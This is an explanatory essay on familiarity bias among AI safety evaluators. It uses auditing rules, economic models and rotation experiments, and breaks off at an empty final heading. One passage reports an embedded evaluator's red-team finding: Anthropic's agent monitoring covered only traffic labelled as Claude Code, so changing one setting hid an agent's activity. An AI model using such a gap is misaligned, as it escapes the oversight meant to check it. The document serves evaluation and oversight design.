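# Rotation, cooling-off periods and outside secondments as remedies for familiarity in AI safety judgments

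## What a familiarity threat is and what the remedies are meant to do

Auditing, banking supervision and nuclear regulation have rules about who may judge an organisation, for how long, and where that person may work afterwards. The rules exist because people who know an organisation well may come to trust it more than the evidence warrants. The same worry now applies to companies that build advanced AI models, where a few people judge whether each new model is safe.

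Suppose an evaluator at such a company is reviewing her fourth model in a row from the same colleagues. She eats lunch with two of them, she cleared the first three models, and she has heard that a senior post on their team may open in the spring. When one of her tests gives an odd result, the team puts it down to a fault in the test setup, as it did last time, and she agrees after ten minutes. She may well be right, since the same explanation held up before, but a stranger would have asked for the logs.

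Three groups make judgments like hers. Internal evaluators are employees of the developer who test its models. A few senior people hold safety decision roles, in which they decide, or formally advise on, whether a model is safe enough to train, use or release. Outside evaluators work for other organisations, and some are embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access to its internal systems.

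### The accountants' definition

Among professions, accountancy has the most developed vocabulary for this situation. Its worldwide ethics rules come from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), whose *Handbook of International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025) defines a familiarity threat as the risk that a long or close relationship with a client or employer will make an accountant "too sympathetic to their interests or too accepting of their work".

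A judge who is too sympathetic sees a problem and goes easy on it, while one who is too accepting stops looking for problems, even if they don't like anyone involved. Either a long or a close relationship is enough to create the threat, so a new auditor whose sister runs the client's finances faces it on her first day. Because the definition covers employers as well as clients, it applies equally to internal and outside evaluators.

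IESBA also distinguishes between an auditor's familiarity with the client and its operations, with its senior managers, and with the financial statements themselves. For an AI evaluator, the counterparts would be the developer's way of working, its managers, and the models and risk reports she reviews repeatedly. If an auditor is close to one manager and that manager leaves, IESBA counts the threat as reduced, even if the auditor stays.

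Familiarity differs from two other threats that can exist from an evaluator's first day. An evaluator who owns shares in the developer has a financial stake in an on-time release, and accountants call this a self-interest threat. An engineer who designs a safeguard and then grades it faces a self-review threat. However, IESBA acknowledges that long service can also create a self-interest threat, when an auditor fears losing an old client or wants to keep a friendship with one of its managers.

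### Independence in fact and in appearance

A judge is independent in fact, which IESBA calls "independence of mind", when nothing that compromises judgment has affected her conclusion. She is independent in appearance when a reasonable and informed outsider would have no good reason to think her judgment was compromised. The outsider need not be an accountant, but knows enough to assess the work and weighs everything the accountant knew or could reasonably have known. A hostile headline alone is therefore not enough to show that a judge lacks independence in appearance.

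Either kind of independence can exist without the other. A close friend may deliver a harsh verdict, and a stranger with no declared conflicts of interest may have stopped arguing months ago. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) examines METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges, a fierce critic of the arrangement, concludes that METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for accountants applied to it. These ties affect how independent METR appears, but they are not evidence that it has softened a finding. METR's stated policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports, so readers can at least apply the outsider's test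 themselves.

Nobody can inspect a state of mind, so rules have to rely on things people can check, such as dates, family ties and job offers. Asking the judge does not help much, because bias can be unconscious, and the evaluator in the example would sincerely report that she feels impartial. Appearance also matters in its own right. When IESBA proposed that lead audit partners stay away from a client for five years instead of two, it was responding partly to concern about how long-standing relationships look to outsiders. Such a rule might increase public trust without changing any audit findings, and a study that only counts missed errors would not capture that benefit.

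### Four routes from familiarity to bias

Familiarity can bend the fourth review in at least four ways, and they do not all respond to the same treatment.

Personal ties are the most obvious source of familiarity. For example, an evaluator may like two of the people whose work a bad report would delay. IESBA's strictest rule on such ties bars anyone from auditing a company while a member of their immediate family is one of its directors. An auditor with another close relationship at the company, such as a friendship, must consult her firm, which might then take her off the team or assign her work outside her friend's area.

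She may also have adopted the group's outlook, which can happen without friendship. After three models she uses the team's vocabulary and shares its sense of which risks are serious and which are theoretical. IESBA lists groupthink as a bias and describes it as a group's tendency to reach decisions without reasoning critically or considering alternatives. It is hard to notice from inside the group because the colleagues who might point out a shared assumption hold it too.

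She is also attached to her own earlier verdicts. If the odd result is real, the same fault may have been present in the third model, and reporting it now means admitting that she missed it. Less consciously, she anchors on the earlier result and gives more weight to evidence that supports it. In the accountants' scheme, this is strictly a self-review threat whenever she relies on the old verdict to reach the new one. It is grouped with familiarity here because she has more verdicts to defend with every year in the post.

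The last route is hope of a future job. IESBA classes this as a self-interest threat when someone works on an audit knowing that she will, or might, join the client later. Audit firms must require their staff to tell the firm when they enter job negotiations with a client. Familiarity plays a part because the judge and the possible employer get to know each other through years of contact. An internal evaluator already works for the developer, so the equivalent for her is her next post, perhaps on the team she reviews.

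### What each remedy does

Rotation replaces the person or firm that does the judging. In auditing, partner rotation replaces only the individual who leads the audit, while firm rotation replaces the whole firm. Tenure is how long a person or firm has served the same client or held the same post. A tenure limit caps that time, so rotation must happen by a known date. IESBA sets the limit at seven years for the lead partner on the audit of a public-interest company.

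A time-out period is how long the rotated person must stay away before coming back, which is five years in that same case. During that time, the partner may not advise the new team or the client on technical questions that affect the audit, or take another role that brings frequent contact with the client's senior managers. IESBA's one exception lets the partner discuss their final year of work with the new team, which leaves room for a handover.

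A cooling-off period is the time that must pass between working for an overseer and working for an organisation it oversees, or the reverse. It is aimed at the revolving door, the movement of staff between the two. Accountants, confusingly, also use "cooling-off" for the time-out period. The terms are worth keeping separate because a time-out period governs a return to the same client, not a change of employer.

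Secondment is a temporary posting in which a person works inside one organisation but stays employed by another. An AI developer could borrow an evaluator from a university for a single model review, and that person might arrive with no friends on the team and no earlier verdicts to protect. But the evaluator starts to become familiar with the team once the posting begins. IESBA treats the loan of an audit firm's staff to a client as a possible threat in itself. It allows such loans only for short periods and without management responsibilities, and it warns that safeguards are often unavailable once the firm has become too closely aligned with management's views. The parallel is loose because those staff go to help the client, not to judge it, but people grow close in the same way, by working side by side.

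Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, match remedies to threats for evaluators who work inside AI developers. They assign rotation to familiarity and to capture (the evaluator's gradual adoption of the developer's interests), cooling-off periods to the hope of a future job, and disclosure to other conflicts of interest. Worked through for the four routes, the matching looks roughly like this:

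| Remedy | Personal ties | Group's outlook | Earlier verdicts | Hope of a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation at a tenure limit | Removes them until new ones form | Helps if the successor comes from outside the group | Successor has none to defend | Little or no effect |
| Time-out period | Lets them fade | Lets it fade | Other people's verdicts come in between | No effect |
| Cooling-off period before joining the developer | No effect | No effect | No effect | Delays the reward |
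| Secondment from outside | Few at first | Outside view at first | None on a first posting | No effect, or makes it worse |

The cooling-off row is mostly empty because the rule addresses a different problem, which is that an evaluator might write a lenient report to help get a job with the developer. An evaluator who may not join the developer for two years can still have dinner with its chief scientist every Friday. A wait may help more when people move in the other direction. When a former employee of the client joins the audit team, IESBA counts the time since she left as relevant to the level of the threat, so a wait before joining may loosen old ties, though not friendships that continue outside work.

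### Money, and the price of a newcomer

Rotation does not change evaluators' financial incentives. If the evaluator moves to other work and a colleague takes over the fifth model, the same company pays them both, and both may hold its shares. The colleague has no friendships to protect or earlier verdicts to defend, but she has the same financial reasons to want the release to go well.

Outside evaluators have their own version of this problem. Under IESBA's rules, fees that the client negotiates and pays create a self-interest threat, whoever does the work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators hold no equity in the developer they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest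 at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. Replacing individual Accenture evaluators every year would not change that relationship, but replacing Accenture would, which is a reason to consider partner rotation and firm rotation separately.

Rotating auditors is no substitute for removing their financial dependence on the company they audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that individual auditors have no direct financial stake in the company, that audit firms avoid relying on any single client for a material share of revenue (other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees), and that payment not depend on the result. These measures may fall short, because an auditor can still suspect that future work or continued access depends on a favourable report. The paper therefore also calls for ways of paying auditors that avoid direct dependence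 on the audited company.

Rotation sacrifices specific knowledge, which is an understanding of one organisation's systems, people and records that a newcomer must acquire from scratch. IESBA calls an understanding of the client fundamental to audit quality in the same sentence that introduces the danger of long association. In return, rotation may produce a fresh-look effect, where more problems are found or reported because a newcomer does the judging.

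Some measures try to avoid the trade-off by keeping the person in place. IESBA suggests giving a long-serving auditor different tasks or having someone from outside the team review her work. Charnock and colleagues similarly propose that embedded evaluators have their findings periodically reviewed by colleagues at the evaluation organisation. Such a reviewer might catch an assumption the evaluator has adopted, without losing the evaluator's knowledge. This works only if the reviewer goes back to the evidence, since a write-up tends to leave out the questions its author no longer thinks to ask.

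In an early trial of embedded evaluation in March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one case, Charnock and colleagues report, the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so changing a single setting hid an agent's traffic from it. An outsider had found flaws that insiders had missed, but METR also reported that some of them would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. With one evaluator and no comparison group, the trial cannot show how much of the result came from the evaluator being new, being skilled or having three weeks to work on nothing else.

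## Theory: how long a judge should stay

METR's evaluator had three weeks at Anthropic, while an audit partner may have seven years with a client. Economists who study auditing have tried to work out what makes one length better than another, and many of them start from the same definition. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the probability, in the market's estimate, that the auditor will both find a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. As a formula:

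quality = (chance of finding a problem) × (chance of reporting it, once found)

Because the chances of finding a problem and reporting it are multiplied, a high chance of one cannot make up for a very low chance of the other. An auditor who finds 90% of problems and reports half of them scores 0.45, which is worse than the 0.5 of an auditor who finds half and reports them all. The accountants' two kinds of familiarity each lower one of these chances. A judge who is too accepting finds fewer problems, and a judge who is too sympathetic reports fewer of the problems she finds.

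DeAngelo's definition treats a problem as either present or absent. In *Measuring Audit Quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng compare it with the main alternative, a 2014 definition under which a better audit gives "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality". The 2014 definition allows for degrees, which suits a risk report that is vague but not false. But DeAngelo's is easier to calculate with, and it separates the benefit of long service from the harm.

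### Future fees

DeAngelo argues in a companion paper, *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (1981), that an auditor may keep quiet about a problem to protect future fees from the client. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out the steps, which are easier to follow with some invented numbers.

Suppose the first audit of a client costs the auditor $100,000 and each later one $80,000, because the auditor has learned the client's books. Five years of audits then cost $420,000. Ignoring interest and normal profit, firms that compete for the contract will bid the price down to $84,000 a year. The winner charges $16,000 less than the first audit costs, a practice called low-balling, and recovers the loss at $4,000 a year over the next four years. If the client dismisses the auditor after the first year, the auditor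 doesn't recover the $16,000. The client knows this, so it can use the threat of dismissal to put pressure on the auditor in any argument about the accounts.

An auditor's other clients create the opposite incentive. An auditor with 50 such clients has $16,000 to lose by offending one of them and $784,000 to lose if the other 49 leave after a scandal. Staying silent is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below about 2%. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms are more independent than small ones because they have more business from other clients to lose if they are caught cheating.

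Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditing has a significant learning curve, which the whole argument depends on. They also found it unclear why a bigger bond should make an auditor better at discovering problems, as opposed to reporting them. A later paper, *A multiperiod model and experimental evidence of independence*, instead derived low first fees from the auditor and client knowing more than outsiders about future costs and quality. It also tested its model in laboratory markets.

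Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter*, looked for leniency toward large clients in local audit offices, where it ought to be strongest. The biggest clients of the five largest American audit firms each made up less than 0.2% of the sales their firm audited, but an average client made up about 8% of the sales its local office audited. If fees make auditors lenient, an office should go easy on its largest clients. Yet among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, larger clients were *more* likely to receive a going-concern report, the auditor's warning that a company may not survive the next year. They also had less room to adjust their reported earnings. Reynolds and Francis attribute this to auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation, which would be worse after a failed audit of a big client.

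That is evidence against the crude version of the fee argument. But the study measured how much a client mattered to an office, not how long the auditor had served, so it didn't test the effects of friendship or old verdicts. The auditor in these models is also calculating and knows what she is giving up. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a process they call moral seduction. If they are right, the threat of exposure deters an auditor less than it does in the models, because she doesn't think she has anything to expose.

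A fixed end date limits the future fees an auditor can lose. In the example, she has only $4,000 left to lose before the fifth audit, and nothing after it. Aier, Jones and Schroeder (2013) expect mandatory firm rotation to shift bargaining power from the client to the auditor, because an auditor who must leave anyway need not worry that a tough opinion will lose her the contract.

### The case against mandatory rotation

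Arruñada and Paz-Ares (1997), in *Mandatory Rotation of Company Auditors*, think mandatory rotation does more harm than good. Their simplest objection is that every forced change adds the cost of rebuilding knowledge specific to the client. With the numbers above, a five-year term costs $84,000 a year, a two-year term $90,000, and annual replacement $100,000. They also argue that rotation distorts competition between audit firms and makes auditors less competent, and therefore less likely to find problems.

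Their more surprising claim is that rotation weakens the incentive to be independent, "at least for diversified auditors". DeAngelo's bond explains the qualification. If terms shrink from five years to two, the surplus at risk with each client after the first audit falls from $16,000 to $10,000. This reduces the temptation by $6,000 but the bond by $294,000, because each of the other 49 clients is also worth $6,000 less. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, treats this spread of fee income as the key element of an auditor's private incentives for quality.

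The argument reverses for an auditor with one client, who has only the temptation. An outside AI evaluator may have only two or three large developers to work for, which makes it much closer to that auditor than to a firm with hundreds of clients. Most of the objection about incentives therefore doesn't apply to AI evaluators, but the objection about lost knowledge still applies in full.

Arruñada and Paz-Ares also drew on experience in countries that had adopted rotation. Opponents of the rule often cite Spain, which introduced it in a 1988 law and dropped it in the 1990s. *Mandatory audit firm rotation in Spain* (2007) drew on parliamentary hearings and newspapers of the time and called the rule "a policy that was never applied". If so, Spain's experience is not evidence for or against rotation. Opponents have better support in Cheynel and Zhou's *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting* (2024),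 which estimated a model of competing audit firms. In the model, longer tenure lowers costs and reduces misstatements, and mandatory rotation disrupts both benefits.

Who picks the successor also matters. Lu and Sivaramakrishnan (2009), in *Mandatory audit firm rotation*, modelled companies that shop for an auditor with a bias they like. A rotation rule makes such a company choose again, and it could choose an auditor who has no ties to its staff but is known for approving whatever accounts it receives.

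### The slippery slope

An auditor who is attached to her earlier verdicts can have a reason to hide problems even if she dislikes the client and has no interest in its fees.

Corona and Randhawa (2010), in *The Auditor's Slippery Slope*, analyze a two-period game between a manager and an audit firm that cares only about its reputation. Concern for reputation, which most people expect to keep auditors honest, can have the opposite effect in this game, because a firm that let an error pass in the first period protects its reputation by hiding the error in the second. The manager also acts strategically and can lead the firm into this concealment.

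In a simplified example, a firm loses 10 units of reputation if it admits an old mistake and 40 if it is caught covering it up. With a one-in-five chance of exposure, the average loss from a cover-up is 8, so the firm stays silent. Raising that chance to one in three makes admitting the mistake the better choice, because the average loss from a cover-up rises to about 13.

A successor has no such mistake to admit, and may gain credit for finding someone else's. Expecting a successor can also give a judge a reason to fix problems before leaving. An account of partner rotation from Singapore Management University describes how an incoming partner who finds last year's audit unsatisfactory may tell colleagues, which damages the departing partner's standing in the firm.

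Corona and Randhawa's auditor is a firm, however, so rotating partners doesn't remove its motive to hide embarrassing mistakes. The new partner may privately think less of the old one and still agree to keep the matter inside the firm. Only a change of firm removes that motive. The problem is worse for internal evaluators at an AI developer, because the developer itself released the earlier model and any staff member who replaced an evaluator would still work for it.

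### A worked example

Comparing the two halves of DeAngelo's formula gives a way to choose a judge's term. The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. As the judge stays longer, the chance of finding a problem rises quickly and then levels off, while the chance of reporting it falls slowly and then faster.

| Year in post | Finds | Reports | Quality that year | Average if the term ends here | Same average, if first-year detection is 0.20 |
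|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.190 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 0.397 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.585 | 0.490 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.688 | 0.611 | 0.539 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.664 | **0.621** | 0.564 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.598 | 0.617 | **0.570** |

Each successor starts again at year one, so if every judge serves the same term, the organisation's long-run quality is the average quality over that term. The best term is the one with the highest average, which here is five years, at about 0.62.

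The rule is to replace the judge when next year's expected quality falls below the average over the term so far. This works when yearly quality rises to a single peak and then declines. The judge is at her best in year four, but she should stay for a fifth year because its expected quality, 0.664, is above her four-year average of 0.611. The manager should replace her after that, because the expected quality of her sixth year, 0.598, is below her five-year average of 0.621. Her sixth year would still be better than a newcomer's first, and a manager who compares only those two numbers will never replace anyone.

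If the job is harder to learn, so that a newcomer finds only 20% of problems in the first year, the average is lower for every term length. It also keeps rising with term length up to year six, the last in the table, so a job that is hard to learn is a reason for long terms.

The averages for four, five and six years differ by about 0.01, while a one-year term averages nearly 0.15 less than the best. With curves like these, changing judges far too often does much more damage than keeping one a year too long. That would change if reporting fell more sharply, or if detection fell at the end because the judge had stopped looking. The University of Kentucky's *Have you kept your auditor too long* gives some support for a late decline, summarising research in which the quality of the audit process fell at long tenures for private clients.

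The table also leaves out most of the fresh-look effect. It treats each year's problem as new, as if a judge who had missed a fault four times still had an 82% chance of finding it on the fifth try. But she probably has a blind spot, and a new judge with half her general skill may be more likely to see that fault. The more an organisation's problems persist from year to year, the shorter the best term becomes. Theory has not settled on a best length, and Ye's (2023) review of the field, *The Theory of Auditing Economics*, found that few theories explain auditor changes at all.

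### When the thing judged changes every few months

A company's accounts look much the same from one year to the next, but an AI evaluator may face a new model every four months. It's unclear whether a five-year limit should then mean five years or five reviews, which at that pace would take 20 months.

Familiarity probably grows with both the number of reviews and the passage of time. Each review adds to the judge's past verdicts, while friendships and job prospects grow with time spent together, whatever is under review. How much a judge learns from repeated reviews depends on how much information carries over from one to the next. *Learning by Doing and Audit Quality* (Beck and Wu, 2006) models an auditor whose beliefs about a client become more precise as audits accumulate. In the simplest case, where the client never changes and every audit is equally informative, the second audit halves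 the variance of the auditor's estimate and the sixth removes only a sixth of what remains. If the client keeps changing, some of the old information becomes outdated between audits, and precision levels off sooner and at a lower level.

Suppose that in the worked example detection still starts at 0.50 but never rises above 0.60, because each new model makes part of last year's knowledge useless. With the same reporting figures, the best term drops from five years to three, and the average is 0.524. The best term is shorter because the veteran still becomes more sympathetic but no longer has much extra knowledge to make up for it.

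But much of what an evaluator knows is about the developer rather than the model. Knowledge of a company's infrastructure, which METR's evaluator needed at Anthropic, may stay useful through several models. Where evaluators rely mainly on such knowledge, the original table is the better guide, even if releases come quickly.

Fast change also has a mixed effect on the slippery slope. People who approved earlier models have no reason to be embarrassed by a fault in a wholly new component, but they do if the fault is in a monitoring system they signed off on that has been running since the model before last. An evaluator's successor should therefore check such long-running components first.

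Averages also count every review equally, which is fine for routine accounts. But if one model in a series is far more dangerous than the others, a developer would not want a new evaluator's weak first review to be of that model.

### Two theories of the revolving door

All of this applies wherever a judge goes afterwards. Economists have two competing accounts of what happens when she may later work for the organisation she judged.

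In the pessimistic account, a regulator's later job at the firm is payment for leniency. Brezis and Weiss (1997) describe a firm that cannot safely pay an open bribe and instead offers regulators later jobs at a higher wage than they could get elsewhere. It does this when its profit from lax regulation exceeds the cost of the jobs. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, which presents an earlier version of the model in De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), argues that no one has to propose the exchange, because regulators still in office can see that the firm hires lenient ones.

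The optimistic account is that employers want skill, and a judge shows skill by being hard to fool. *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che, 1995) gives two reasons why the prospect of an industry job may improve a regulator's work. She invests in expertise that the industry values, which can also make her a better regulator, and she may regulate more aggressively to advertise that expertise. Che also finds a possible benefit in corruption, though it is hardly a basis for a hiring policy. A regulator who hopes to sell her silence must first find something worth hiding, so she looks harder, and the deal sometimes falls through. In DeAngelo's terms, if detection rose from 0.50 to 0.80 while reporting fell from 1.00 to 0.70, quality, the product of the two, would rise from 0.50 to 0.56.

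Writers often cite Salant's *Behind the Revolving Door* (1995) alongside Che, but Salant's argument is about investment, not about displaying skill. When regulators and a firm's managers have limited terms that end together, the firm has little incentive to invest. Staggered terms and later industry jobs can sustain a better arrangement, in which each side responds to the other's past behaviour. This is a reason to tolerate the revolving door, but not a reason to expect regulators to be strict.

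Leniency and displayed skill should leave different traces:

| What to observe | If the job rewards leniency | If the job rewards skill |
|---|---|---|
| Past record of people the industry hires | Milder than colleagues' on similar cases | Tougher, with more technically difficult findings |
| Who gets the mild treatment | Mainly the future employer | Nobody in particular |
| Faults that surface later | More in work that the leavers had cleared | Fewer |
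| Conduct after a longer cooling-off period begins | Tougher | Less effort, or fewer able recruits |

The hiring record in the top row is the easiest evidence to collect and the least reliable. Able people tend to find more problems and get more job offers, whether or not they have the offers in mind. A change in the rules is more informative because it alters the reward while many of the same people stay in their jobs. Studies of job moves have used both kinds of evidence.

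If industry jobs reward leniency, a long cooling-off period protects against it with few drawbacks. If they reward skill, the same rule discourages the people an overseer most wants to hire. De Chiara and Schwarz add that regulators may demand higher pay if they can't move to industry later. They prefer a compromise in which the restriction depends on what the regulator reported. For example, someone who reported a fault could join the firm immediately, while someone who cleared the firm would have to wait. The danger is that a regulator who wants a job there would then make sure to find a fault.

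Leniency has causes other than the hope of a job. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, proposes that officials sometimes make bad decisions to keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes out of public view. Using data on American state utility commissions and the electricity companies they regulate, Leaver rejected the capture explanation and found the results consistent with this proposal. An evaluator who accepts a weak explanation to avoid a row the week before a release may leave the same record as one who hopes to join the team, but a cooling-off period would not address the first motive.

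## Laboratory experiments on rotation

In field data, different motives for leniency can look the same. An experimenter can separate them by controlling what each person is paid for and who will meet again. Random assignment also guards against selection bias. Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey point out in *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality* that auditors tend to drop their more aggressive clients over time, while aggressive companies tend to go through several auditors. Long relationships would therefore look healthier than short ones even if tenure had no effect on judgment.

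### When leniency pays

Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001), in *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements*, built a small market in which an auditor could gain by pleasing the manager. Van Elten (2018) describes the rules in *Essays on Experimental Audit Research*. Students played in pairs for 25 rounds. In each round, the manager invested in a project without knowing whether its profits would be high or low. The auditor received private information about the profits and wrote a report. She kept her post automatically if she reported high profits, but if she reported low profits, the manager could dismiss her, and she then earned nothing for at least one round. She risked a fine, however, if her report contradicted her information.

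The researchers compared four markets. One had no rules about changing auditors, and the others required retention, rotation after at most four rounds, or both. Auditors were less willing to issue biased reports in the two markets with rotation. In the two without rotation, many managers chose to keep the same auditor for several rounds, and those auditors reported more favourably. Rotation also had a drawback, because managers in lasting relationships with an auditor invested more.

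The bias in this market comes from fear of losing future fees. Of the four routes, hope of a job is the closest match, since in both cases the person under review controls part of the judge's future income. Personal ties and past verdicts play little part. Van Elten adds that these auditors reported only to the manager and had no investor to protect, so an honest report may reflect only a wish to avoid the fine.

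In a bargaining game by Wang and Tuttle (2009), which van Elten also reviews, students playing auditor and client used a chat program to agree on the value of an asset. Auditors who had to change clients after three rounds cooperated less with their clients. However, almost no auditor stayed unemployed for more than one round, so auditors had little reason to fear dismissal, and rotation could do little to reduce that fear.

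The clearest numbers come from a bribery game that Abbink ran with students in Bonn (*Staff Rotation*, 1999; published in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*). A firm may offer a public official up to 9 talers, the game's currency, and pays a fee of 2 talers to make the offer. If she accepts, she receives three times the amount, and both players face a 0.3% chance of losing everything. She then chooses between an honest decision, which pays each of them 36 talers, and a harmful one, which pays the firm 56 and her 30 but costs each of the 16 other people in the room 3 talers.

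A bribe of 6 talers leaves both players with 48 if she makes the harmful decision. But she can keep the money and earn 6 talers more by being honest, so a firm that expects this has no reason to pay. In a fixed pair, the firm can give her a reason to make the harmful decision by paying her again only if she does.

Abbink had 54 students play 30 rounds with a new random partner each time, and compared them with 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment. With random partners, the average offer fell from 2.93 talers a round to 1.65, and the share of harmful decisions fell from 43.3% to 14.3%. Officials who received an offer also reciprocated less often. The two groups played months or more apart, so the comparison is not fully randomised, but the software was the same and the instructions differed only on how players were paired.

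Later experiments agree that rotation reduces corruption among officials, but disagree on whether it deters firms from offering bribes. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries were less likely to return the favour for a bribe when dealing with strangers. German firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning the favour. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions.

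These games also come closest to modelling an official's hope of a job with the firm. Rotation works in the games because it ends the dealings between firm and official, but a real company can still hire an official, or an AI evaluator, after she has moved to another post.

### Asking about honesty or dishonesty

Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey (2015) removed the threat of dismissal in *The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers*. Van Elten notes that their participants were students playing in pairs. A manager chose aggressive or conservative accounting and told the auditor, truthfully or not, which it was. The auditor then chose a cheap or an expensive audit. The cheap audit was her best choice if the accounting was conservative and her worst if it was aggressive. Aggressive accounting gave the manager the best result if the auditor chose the cheap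 audit and the worst if she chose the expensive one.

Some auditors faced the same manager for all 20 rounds, and others faced a new one every round. Before choosing an audit, some had to rate how honest the manager's message was, and others how dishonest. Although the two questions are logically the same, rotation improved the audits of people who rated honesty and worsened the audits of people who rated dishonesty.

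The explanation is that people judge a possibility partly by how many reasons for it they can call to mind. An auditor who knows the manager has material for whichever possibility she considers, while a newcomer has little for either:

| Question put to the auditor | Same manager throughout | New manager every round |
|---|---|---|
| How honest is the message? | Finds many reasons to believe it, and checks too little | Finds few reasons to believe it, and checks more |
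| How dishonest is the message? | Finds many reasons to doubt it, and checks more | Finds few reasons to doubt it, and checks too little |

A veteran AI evaluator who is asked whether an odd result is probably a fault in the test setup remembers that the last one was. If she is asked how that explanation could be wrong, she may remember a log that was missing from an earlier review. A newcomer has neither memory. Bowlin and colleagues suggest that prompting auditors to be sceptical may therefore cost less than rotating them.

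Because the players were anonymous, this experiment is about becoming too accepting, not about friendship. Of the four routes, it is closest to adopting the group's outlook. It doesn't show whether one well-placed question still works after the fortieth review. The journal published a one-page correction to the paper in 2024, which anyone using its exact figures should check.

### Taking a side

Bias can arise without a bribe or a friendship. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States, and told half to imagine that the company in question had hired them and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The auditors had good reason to be careful, because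 they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, which closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The second experiment put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. They negotiated over a company that a panel of professors valued at $14 million. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private valuation and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the panel's. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Whether agents received a fixed fee, a share of the gains or the prospect of future business made no significant difference. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, when they were $4.2 million below the panel, so even with a bonus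 for accuracy they could not correct for the full bias.

A third experiment, with another 112 volunteers, tested personal ties. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them and only exchanged paperwork, and some first spent a few minutes talking about things like home towns and hobbies. The two sides' private valuations again differed, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million, but closeness had no significant effect. This is weak evidence against the friendship route, because a few minutes of small talk is not a friendship and there were only 56 agents across six conditions. Agents who never met their clients were less biased ($1.4 million against $3.5 million), but chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in nine.

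The stronger result is about outlook. If working for one side is enough to bias someone's private judgment, rotating an internal evaluator achieves little, because her successor works for the same side.

Bauer (2015), in *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience*, reached a similar conclusion about auditors who had no history with the client. Those who identified more strongly with the client because they shared its values agreed more with its preferred accounting, but not when Bauer first reminded them of their professional identity. He proposes such reminders as a cheaper alternative to rotation, but the evidence for them is mixed. In Bauer's 2011 thesis, a second experiment was inconclusive, and simply having a strong professional identity did not make auditors agree less with the client. In a non-experimental study, Öhman and Svanberg (2015) also found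 that identifying with the profession did not seem to offset identifying with the client.

The closest parallel to staff evaluators at an AI developer is an experiment with internal auditors by Burt and Libby (2021), in *Organizational identity, professional identity salience and internal auditors' assessments of the severity*. Reminding the auditors of their professional identity changed how much their attachment to their own organisation affected their ratings of weaknesses in its controls.

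Liking a client can affect an auditor's judgment, though not always in the direction that rotation rules assume. Smith School of Business' *Auditor's Dilemma* describes research in which auditors who felt more affinity for a client proposed smaller corrections to its accounts. But when clients applied very heavy pressure, auditors who felt it threatened their independence pushed back. In Van Elten's own experiment, 240 students played investors, managers and auditors. Auditors who stayed with the same manager formed closer relationships, but they also protected investors better, negotiating more constructively and being more willing to reject a bad outcome. This advantage disappeared when the auditor had too little power over the manager, so AI safety evaluators who can only advise may not benefit from it.

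An auditor's feelings about a client can affect even a reviewer who has never met the client. Bloomberg BNA's *Study Suggests Audit Reviews Can Absorb Biases of Auditors* (2015) reports an experiment in which 119 audit managers and senior managers received identical background information about a client. Their recommendations could differ widely depending on whether they heard that the auditor had found the client's controller (its head of accounting) "extremely pleasant" or arrogant and condescending. An outside review of an embedded evaluator's findings would work better if the file left out such remarks.

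### Old verdicts and final years

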